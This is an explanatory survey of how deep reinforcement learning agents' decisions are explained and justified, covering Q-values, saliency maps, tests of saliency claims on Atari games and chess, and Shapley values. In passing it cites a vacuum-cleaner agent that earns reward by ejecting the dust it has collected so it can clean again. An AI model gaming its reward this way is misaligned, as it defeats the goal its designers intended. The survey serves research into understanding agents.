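# Explaining the Decisions of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents, and Justifying Them Where Safety Matters

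## What a deep reinforcement learning agent computes, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and repeats this many times. Training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring higher scores. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari games and Go, control robots and propose medical treatments. The network may contain millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the agent took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that looks for other ways to find the reason.

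People most want reasons for an agent's actions when a wrong action does harm. A doctor who receives a recommended dose from an agent will want to know what in the patient's record led to it and whether the dose is right. Explaining what led to the dose can look much like showing that it is right, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that resemblance.

### States, rewards and Q-values

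*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard terms. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation made up of features, such as the pixels on a screen or a patient's pulse and blood pressure. The agent then selects an action from a set of possible actions. It selects according to its policy, which gives every action a probability in every state. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

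The agent's goal is a large return. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, does the shrinking:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return depends partly on chance, so the useful quantities are averages. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

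Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a toy world that makes a convenient example. An agent moves over a grid of squares, picks up a coloured key and carries it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one brings a large penalty with a small probability. Now put some invented numbers on it. Opening the lock earns 10 points, a slip on the ice costs 50 and ends the game, and γ is 0.9. The agent has its key and stands at the edge of the ice, with the lock on the far side. If it steps onto the ice, it slips one time in twenty and otherwise opens the lock at once:

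Q(ice) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7.0

The way round takes three steps and carries no risk, but the 10 points arrive two steps later:

Q(detour) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

An agent that takes the action with the higher Q-value takes the detour. If γ is changed to 0.8, the detour is worth only 6.4, so the same agent crosses the ice, even though the ice is no safer. Part of the reason for an action can therefore be a number that a designer set before training, which inspecting the grid would not reveal.

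### Two kinds of network, and learning from records

Most real problems have far too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates the values instead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced one such design, the deep Q-network, or DQN, and applied it to seven video games. Its input is the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is an estimated Q-value for each legal move (between 4 and 18 moves, depending on the game). The agent plays the move with the highest estimate, except for a share of moves it makes at random to explore. During training, the program stores every move with its reward and the screen that followed. It draws random batches from this store and nudges each estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the network's own earlier estimate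 of the best Q-value in the next state, discounted by γ.

Because scores differ greatly from game to game, the researchers in that work changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. A Q-value of 6 in one of their networks therefore does not predict six points in the game, and training gave the agent no reason to prefer a large positive reward to a small one.

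Actor-critic agents have a different output. In the A3C agent that Mnih and colleagues built in 2016, one network ends in two branches. The actor branch gives each action a probability, and the critic branch estimates V for the current state. After a few steps, the program adds the rewards it has collected to the critic's estimate for the state it reached, then subtracts the critic's estimate for the state where it started. The result is an estimate of the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Training makes actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate more probable and the others less so. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which keeps this arrangement but changes the training objective so that there is no further gain once an update has moved an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent,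 from its old level.

An agent's design determines what a person can read directly from its output. At the edge of the ice, a DQN agent with accurate estimates would output expected returns of 7.0 and 8.1 for the two routes, showing that the decision was fairly close. An A3C or PPO agent might output probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent for choosing each route, along with a value of 7.88 (0.2 × 7.0 + 0.8 × 8.1). Further training could raise the 80 per cent to 99 while the gap in expected return stayed at 1.1 points, so a high probability for one route is not evidence that the choice makes a large difference to the return.

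Agents of both kinds usually learn by acting, and they act badly early in training, so it would be unsafe to train them on patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative, in which the algorithm gets a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards and must produce the best policy it can without trying anything out. In medicine, the records are treatment histories and the actions are what the doctors did. Researchers have trained agents for sepsis this way. But a policy that improves on the doctors must sometimes depart from what they did, and the records do not show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

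### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

At any single step, a policy is much like an image classifier in that it takes in features and outputs one choice. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge this similarity, which let researchers reuse several classifier methods with hardly any change. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) nonetheless describes explaining agents as inherently different from explaining classifiers, and harder. Three differences support that view.

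For most states that an agent meets, nobody has recorded the right action. Someone who trains a network to recognise tumours, by contrast, has labelled scans, and so can identify the network's mistakes before trying to explain them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) contrasts a classifier's aim of giving the right answer with an agent's aim of maximising a reward signal that stands in for somebody's goal. That signal may represent the goal poorly. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that earns a high reward by ejecting the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning.

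In the Atari games, feedback about a move may also come thousands of time steps later, after thousands of other moves have contributed to it. The cause of a decision can lie outside the current moment too. Gajcin and Dusparic explain why the agent in the grid might turn right by citing a past event (it picked up the blue key), a future goal (it is heading for the blue lock) and a preference (it trades safety for speed). An explanation that only highlights the important squares in the present view would miss most of this.

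Describing the agent in terms of goals and plans requires some caution. "It is heading for the blue lock" may be an excellent summary of the behaviour even if no part of the network corresponds to a plan. DQN learns without building a model of the game, and its 8.1 for the detour is a single total with no breakdown by event. Finding out which future events the number reflects requires another method, and the resulting reconstruction can be wrong.

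Finally, the agent's actions change what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that if the best move is to go left, the training data will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. Levine and colleagues show how badly this can affect a policy that learns from records alone. If the policy imitates perfect advice and errs at a rate ε on states like those in the records, the best general bound on its number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. This is because the first mistake can take the agent into a state unlike any it learned from, where the error rate ε no longer applies. If the agent can also gather new states by following its own policy, and receives advice on those, the bound grows only as Hε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 20 steps, the two terms are 4 and 0.2.

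The same problem affects explanations. Many of them depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or the state had been different. Working this out means using the network's outputs for states that training rarely covered, where they are less reliable.

### What a person may ask

People who ask for an explanation of an agent may want quite different things. For the agent at the edge of the ice, with γ at 0.9 and accurate Q-values, the questions and their answers might run like this:

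- Which inputs mattered? The ice ahead and the position of the lock, and not the colour of the floor elsewhere.
- Why this action and not another? The detour promised 8.1 and the ice 7.0.
- What does the agent expect to follow? Three safe steps and an open lock. ("Expect" is shorthand for the outcomes that its value estimate reflects.)
- Which moments decided the outcome? The choice at the edge of the ice. Once the agent had set out on the detour, the rest was routine.
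- What does the policy do in general? It walks round ice when the detour takes four steps or fewer, and crosses when the detour is longer, because 0.9³ × 10 is 7.29 and 0.9⁴ × 10 is 6.56.

Only the last answer would have shown in advance that this cautious-looking agent will step onto the ice some other day. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and an explanation of the whole policy global. Answers about decisive moments concern a whole episode and fit neither label well.

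A second distinction, which *TREX* (2026) draws in the usual way, is between agents that are readable by design and agents that are explained after training. Builders make an agent readable by restricting it to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program. For other agents, a separate method produces a post-hoc explanation of the trained network. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives the simplest readable case, a small table of Q-values in which a user can look up why one action beats another. The ice world would fit in such a table, but an Atari agent, whose input is 28,224 pixels, would not. A surrogate policy, which is a readable model trained to imitate the network's choices, is a compromise. People can follow it, but it comes after the fact and is a different model from the network.

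*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain. It counts 175 works on policies, 89 on single actions and only 11 on sequences of actions. Saulières attributes this imbalance to the influence of work on classifiers. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) instead sorts methods by whether they single out features, states or training data, or make the model itself readable.

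### Explanation and justification

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the agent's action. Fidelity is a narrower notion that measures how closely a surrogate policy's choices match the network's. Cheng and colleagues discuss both under one heading, but a surrogate can have high fidelity without giving a faithful explanation. Suppose the ice was on the left in every training grid. A decision tree with the rule "avoid the left" might agree with the network in 99 states out of 100, which is high fidelity. If the network responds to ice and not to position, the tree still gives the wrong reason, and it will also choose the wrong action in a grid with ice on the right.

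Neither property bears on whether the action was good. That requires a justification, meaning evidence and argument that an action or policy is right, or acceptably safe. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition in which an explanation answers how the system arrived at its prediction, while a justification answers why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly defines explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. The actual reasons may also be good ones, and in a well-designed system one would hope they often are. Usage varies widely, though, and *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) finds writers who treat the words as synonyms.

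The distinction is older than deep learning. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, explained themselves by putting those rules into words. This proved inadequate, so developers began to supply arguments for particular decisions, and researchers argued that these justifications made people more willing to adopt the systems. The review warns that such justification can turn into persuasion. It can also focus too narrowly on individual actions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) holds that justification should cover the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it may affect, and that the developers and the authorities who use it are responsible for showing that it is reliable. There are good reasons to take this wider view of an agent. The decision to walk round the ice was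 sound, but the same policy crosses the ice whenever the detour takes five steps.

A small change to the example shows that a faithful explanation may not justify a decision. Suppose the designer mistakenly enters the penalty for a slip as 5 instead of 50. The Q-value of the ice becomes 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and the agent crosses. A faithful explanation would be that the agent crossed because 9.25 exceeds 8.1, and that the danger of a slip lowered the total by only 0.25. This explanation is true, but crossing is still the wrong decision, because with the correct penalty it is worth only 7.0. An attentive reader might find the error from the explanation, but only if she already knew the correct penalty, which she could not have learned from the network.

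## Saliency maps: which parts of the input changed the action

A saliency map scores each feature of the input by how much the agent's output changes when that feature changes. For an agent that plays from the screen, the features are pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heat map over the game image. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, call saliency maps the most common kind of explanation for agents with visual input. Researchers must choose how to alter a feature and how to measure the change in the output, and both choices affect the map more than one might expect.

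### Gradient maps

The simplest method takes a slope. Let f be the output to explain, such as the Q-value of the chosen move, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The saliency of the pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the output rises as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Training a network already requires slopes of this kind, so a program can score every pixel in one backward pass. The method also goes by the name of Jacobian saliency, after the mathematical term for a table of such slopes.

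Gradient saliency maps are exactly defined but hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, say the maps are of "generally poor quality" because a gradient describes the small change to the input that would raise the output fastest, and that change often has no physical meaning. For example, it might brighten scattered parts of a ball by one per cent, whereas in the game the ball would move or disappear. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, add that a gradient depends only on how the network behaves very close to the current input.

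Some variants, such as Grad-CAM, produce smoother pictures. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at one of the network's internal layers and turns it into a coarse heat map. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp et al., 2019) applied it to BeamRider, a shooting game, and compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one. Both agents' maps highlighted the two enemy saucers, but the fully trained agent's did so more strongly. In one frame, some of the heat lay along the path of the agent's own laser, which was about to hit a saucer. Weitkamp et al. suggest this could mean that the agent "knows it will hit the target". That interpretation is a guess that goes beyond what the map measures, and much of the later dispute about saliency maps concerns guesses of this sort.

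### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change to the input that a person could interpret, so they blurred one small region at a time. Their agents were A3C agents with a memory layer, and each frame was 80 by 80 grey pixels. The method runs as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Choose a location (i, j) and make a mask M, which is close to 1 at that location and fades to 0 over several pixels.
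3. Blend the two frames: I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge.
4. Run the network on I and on I′, and compare the outputs.
5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 locations, and enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

The comparison in step 4 gives two scores, one for the actor and one for the critic:

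S_π = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π_u(I) is the list of logits, the raw numbers (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities. The first score is half the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. Greydanus and colleagues preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds new edges and a new colour. They interpret the blur as adding uncertainty about position. For example, blurring the ball in Pong leaves the network less information about where the ball is.

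Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, "not even the ball". They concluded that the game was so predictable that the agent didn't need to follow the ball, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. But the agent may have relied on its memory of the ball instead. That would produce much the same map, because the method blurs only the current frame and the agent's memory still holds information from earlier, sharp frames.

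Saliency maps had a more practical success with an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The map showed no saliency on the ghosts, which the player is supposed to avoid. Although a saliency map doesn't display the reward function, this one prompted the researchers to inspect it, and they found that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

### The hint-pixel test

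Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps show what an agent relies on by adding a useful feature to the input. They took a strong agent as an expert and encoded its most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame. They then trained one group of networks to predict the expert's policy from these frames. A control group got random hint pixels, so it had to rely on the game itself. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but could do so with the saliency maps in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

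They then surveyed 31 students, who watched one network of each kind play Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and said each time which had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the overfitted network fell from 15 to 8, and the number who chose the control rose from 11 to 18. The other five could not tell either time. With the maps, 21 students identified the hint pixels as the overfitted network's main source of information. Every student saw the plain videos first, so watching the networks a second time may account for some of the change, but in free-text answers students generally cited the highlighted pixels as their reason for switching.

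This is good evidence that a blur map can locate a feature that a network depends on, but the case was an easy one because the hint pixels never moved, had a single meaning and revealed the answer. The networks had also learned by imitating an expert, not from reward.

### Explaining one action: object saliency and SARFA

The blur score adds up changes in the outputs for all actions, including those the agent didn't choose. Puri and colleagues show why this can mislead, using a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps the opponent's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap. But removing it changes the value of nearly every move, so the blur formula, applied by removing pieces instead of blurring, marks it as important.

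Object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues proposed in 2018, is narrower. A program finds whole objects on the screen by matching them to templates and paints over one of them with the background colour. The score is the resulting drop in the Q-value of the chosen action, â:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where s′ is the altered state. The white queen still scores highly, because the bishop move also loses value when she leaves the board.

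Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to exclude such features. The first part of the score is specificity. It converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, then measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

A loss that all actions have in common leaves the shares unchanged, and Δp is then zero. The second part, relevance, concerns the other actions. Leave out â, convert the remaining Q-values into shares P_rem, and measure how far these shares have moved. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they come apart:

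D = KL(P_rem(s′) ‖ P_rem(s))

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the alteration leaves the balance among the rejected actions alone, and it approaches 0 if the balance changes greatly. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and takes the first, whose share is 0.67. The table compares three possible effects of altering a feature. (For a network that outputs Q-values, the blur formula uses them in place of logits.)

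| Q-values after the change | Blur formula | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

In the top row, every action loses one point, as when the white queen disappears. The choice is unaffected, and only SARFA gives a score of zero. In the middle row, only the chosen action's value drops sharply. Its share falls by 0.45 and K stays at 1, which gives a score of 0.62. In the bottom row, the chosen action keeps its value, but the third action overtakes it. The chosen action's share falls by 0.42, nearly as much as in the middle row, but K drops to 0.55, which lowers the score to 0.48.

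It is debatable whether the bottom row deserves a lower score than the middle one. In the chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 would make a different bishop move more attractive, and Puri and colleagues want the pawn to count for little. But someone asking why Stockfish did not play that move needs to know about the pawn. The agent at the edge of the ice is a clearer example. If the ice vanished, the value of the direct route would rise from 7.0 to 10, and the detour would stay at 8.1. Object saliency gives the ice a score of 0, although the ice is the only reason for the detour. SARFA gives it 0.77, because there is only one rejected action, so the balance among rejected actions cannot change and K stays at 1.

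Puri and colleagues tested the maps by asking forty good club players to solve fifteen chess puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces that influenced Stockfish's move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Blur formula | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Object saliency | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The paper's text describes the object maps as marginally better than no map, but in the last row of the table, players who had them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so the comparison with object saliency is best left aside. It is also unclear what the SARFA result means. Each puzzle had a correct move, and a map of the pieces involved in it is a hint, which can help players even if it does not accurately show how the program found the move.

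The same doubt applies to a second test, which measured SARFA's agreement with three expert players who marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. The agreement was close, with an area under the curve of 0.92. This is the chance that a piece the experts marked gets a higher score than one they did not, and guessing would give 0.5. The version of Stockfish in these tests also chose its moves by searching ahead with hand-made evaluation rules, not with a trained network, although Puri and colleagues do show example maps for deep reinforcement learning agents that play chess and Go.

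The paper acknowledges several limits of this method. Removing pieces cannot reveal that an empty square mattered. Some removals create impossible positions, which is why the method never removes a king. The method also alters only one feature at a time, so if two rooks guard the same square and either would be enough, removing one changes little and both get low scores. Shapley values address this by altering features in combination.

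### Testing the claims that people draw from maps

By 2019, researchers were regularly citing saliency maps as evidence of what their agents had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments produced more saliency maps. Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

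Atrey and colleagues suggest stating a claim so that an experiment could refute it: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then alter the game and check whether the saliency changes to match. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a version of some Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of any object. They trained agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and made gradient, blur and object maps of each altered game.

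Atrey and colleagues first tested a popular claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks in a row. Saliency maps tend to highlight the area around the tunnel, and people have inferred that the agent aims at it. If so, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. The pattern also changed when they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. Much of the saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

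The second case came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, with 50 runs of each. The agent's reward fell by differing amounts, but saliency on the score changed little. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency lay between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but three of the four p-values in its table are below 0.001. The correlations are still weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

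The Amidar result only partly undermines the saliency maps. Changing the score hurt the agent's performance, so the agent did depend on it, as the maps had suggested. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm performance most.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In the object maps of 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between distance and saliency. When they moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant. They report the same for blur maps, but their tables again show slightly more support for the claim. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Most of this relation disappeared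 under intervention, where only one enemy had a significant correlation, of −0.13. The correlations in ordinary play may therefore have come from something other than distance, such as the part of the maze where the encounter took place.

### Inputs that no game would produce

Atrey and colleagues also object to blurring more generally, because it produces pictures that no state of the game would produce. An Atari game holds a state (the positions of the objects, the score) and draws the screen from it by fixed rules. Moving an enemy in Toybox changes the state, and the game then draws a normal screen. A blur changes the pixels after the game has drawn them. The network has never trained on a half-blurred ball, so its output for that picture may be close to arbitrary. A high saliency score could mean that the agent relies on the ball, or only that the blur disrupts the network.

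The problem could be worse for a patient's record than for a game screen. A black patch in an Atari game at least resembles the background, but blood pressure has no neutral value to substitute. A reading of zero would mean the patient is dead, and an average reading would describe a different patient.

Altering the game can also mislead. An agent that always digs on the left may never have encountered a tunnel on the right, so the Breakout agent's response to the reflected wall might be unreliable too. The original map could have correctly shown a habit of attacking one side of the wall, and only the broader claim about tunnels would then be wrong. Huber and colleagues similarly point out that these experiments cannot show whether a map was faulty or people misread it.

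The hint-pixel test and the Breakout experiment do not conflict. The first tested whether a region mattered, and the blur map gave the right answer. The second tested what the agent was doing with the region, which is much harder to establish. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that a map indicates that an element is important but not why. They found an example in Pong, where nobody had planted a cue. Their agents scored well, and the maps suggested sensible reasons for the agents' moves, but the agents could no longer catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's.

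### Checking maps without a human reader

One way to separate faulty maps from faulty readings is to test the maps without human readers. In the first version of their benchmark, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) trained DQN agents on four Atari games and compared five methods that work by altering the input, including the blur method, SARFA and occlusion. Occlusion covers one square patch at a time and records the effect on the chosen action's Q-value. They used 1,000 states for each game.

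Their first test was a sanity check that other researchers had devised for image classifiers. It replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the network learned should change drastically. Most maps did, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random. This is a serious fault because the output layer turns the network's internal features into a preference for one action.

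The likely cause is that the blur score sums over all the actions. A DQN's output layer multiplies a list of internal features, h, by a table of weights, W, so the score is ½‖W(h − h′)‖², where h′ is the features after the blur. Even if W contains random numbers, the score will be large wherever the blur changes the features a lot. Huber and colleagues tried black circles in place of the blur, which hardly helped. When they scored only the chosen action, as occlusion does, the maps depended far more on the output layer. This supports the complaint by Puri and colleagues that the blur formula is not specific to the action it is meant to explain.

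The second test started from a screen with every pixel replaced. It then restored the pixels in 84 steps, beginning with those that the map ranked highest, and tracked the network's output. A faithful map should restore the output quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran the test with black and with random pixels as the filling. They also tracked two outputs: the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the state is, and the advantage of the chosen action. SARFA did best on advantage when the filling was black, and occlusion usually did well on Q-values. No method did well throughout, and the results for SARFA in Ms. Pac-Man, measured on advantage, suggest why:

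| Map | Black filling | Random filling |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, made with black patches | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, made with blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black patches, SARFA had the best result of all the methods in the main comparison under one filling and the worst under the other, where a map of random scores did better. Using a blur instead of black patches reversed the pattern. A map of this kind shows how sensitive the network is to one sort of damage, and other damage can rank the pixels differently. For advantage with random filling, random maps also did better than all the methods in the main comparison in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though by margins much smaller than the variation between states.

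This difficulty also arises outside games. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, notes that the results of these tests depend on the size of the altered patches and what replaces them, and that filling them with a fixed value can distort the result. When a developer reports that a saliency map passed a faithfulness test, readers can therefore conclude little unless they know what replaced the patches.

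### From a map to a prediction

More recent work has taken the advice to follow maps with experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each kind of object over a fixed set of 50 frames, rather than interpreting single frames, and tracked the totals through training. They mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the network's output back through the layers to the pixels.

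In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the saliency was on the bricks for agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN (a variant that learns the spread of possible returns). For A2C and PPO agents, it was about 20 per cent. They then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had little saliency for any of the agents, had no measurable effect. The difference in saliency between the algorithms also appeared in gradient maps and blur maps.

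A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls, only one of which earned a reward. The maps also put some saliency on the worthless ball, and in trials where the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change the agents' preferences.

These results partly restore the case for saliency maps, because the totals predicted a weakness that the game scores had hidden. They also confirm Atrey and colleagues' main point, because the maps only suggested the weakness, and recolouring the bricks was needed to establish it. A drawback of the method is that someone must decide in advance which objects to count. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide relations such as distance and speed, which may be what an agent responds to.

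All this work lacks an agent whose real reasons for acting are known from the start. Some researchers have compared maps with human gaze instead, and Saulières describes a study in which the two became more similar as agents learned. But an agent may play well without using the same information as a person. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for a feature they had inserted themselves.

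Maier and colleagues have begun to build a better test. They rebuilt the Atari console, whose every part is known, in software that reproduces 64 games exactly and lets a program compute gradients through the machine. In Space Invaders, an ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero, although the joystick moves the player's cannon, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the joystick signal does not alter it. After they smoothed that step, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon, as it should. They have not yet ranked saliency methods on the machine or used it to study a trained agent.

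## Shapley values: dividing credit among input features

If two rooks guard the same square, removing either one alone changes little, so a method that removes one piece at a time scores both as unimportant. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging a feature's effect over every possible combination of the other features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the result of a joint effort among its contributors. When the method is used to explain an agent, the contributors are the features of the state.

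### The formula and its axioms

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority to pass, so no party can win alone, but any two can. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the party whose arrival secures the majority gets the credit. That is always the second party to arrive, and each party comes second in a third of the possible orders. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats.

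For player i in a game with n players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that leaves out player i, and v(C) is what that group achieves by itself. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i in a random order of the players. The second bracket is what i adds by joining C. For the two rooks, v is 0 with neither and 1 with either or both. Whichever rook comes first gets the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

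The formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, which is the difference between v with all the players and v with none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

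Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four axioms. This is the main argument for preferring Shapley values to other saliency scores, but the axioms determine only how to divide v among the features, not how to choose v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of v as often the most consequential one in the method.

### Acting on part of the state

Game theorists call v the characteristic function. For an agent, v(C) should be what the agent would do if only the features in C were available. An ordinary policy network can't compute this because it requires a complete state as input.

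Beechey and colleagues show how much depends on filling this gap. A self-driving vehicle finds its way by road signs, each of which shows a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. The second points left and reads 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. Consider two agents that could be driving. Agent A follows the arrow and, if it can't see one, turns at random. Agent B can use either cue, since it also turns right on reading 10 miles. At the first junction, their probabilities of turning right are:

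| Visible part of the sign | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. For Agent A:

direction = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

distance = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

For Agent B, the direction gets ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and so does the distance. The scores for turning left are the negatives of these. The two agents act alike when the whole sign is visible, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them drive. Their scores differ only because they would behave differently with part of the sign covered.

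For a trained network, somebody has to decide what "covered" means. One could train a new agent on each subset of features, but that agent would be solving a different problem and might not resemble the original. One could feed the network a placeholder such as zero, but its training gave it no reason to treat zero as "unknown". Beechey and colleagues instead average the agent's own policy over the states it visits that match the known features:

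v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Here π(S, a) is the probability of action a in state S, and the condition restricts the average to states that match the current one on the features in C. This average is the closest to the original policy, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only those features.

In the example, the vehicle makes half its decisions at each sign. The reading "10 miles" occurs only at the first sign, where the vehicle always turns right, so the distance alone is enough to identify the turn. The rule therefore yields Agent B's scores, 0.25 each for the arrow and the distance. Yet the paper describes this vehicle as following the arrows and not using the distances, so half the credit for the turn goes to a feature that did not affect it.

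### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

This averaging rule is part of the SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which distinguishes three things one might explain. Behaviour is the probability of an action, as above. The outcome is the expected return when the agent must act without some features in the state being explained but sees all features in every other state. A prediction is an estimate of the return, such as the output of a value network.

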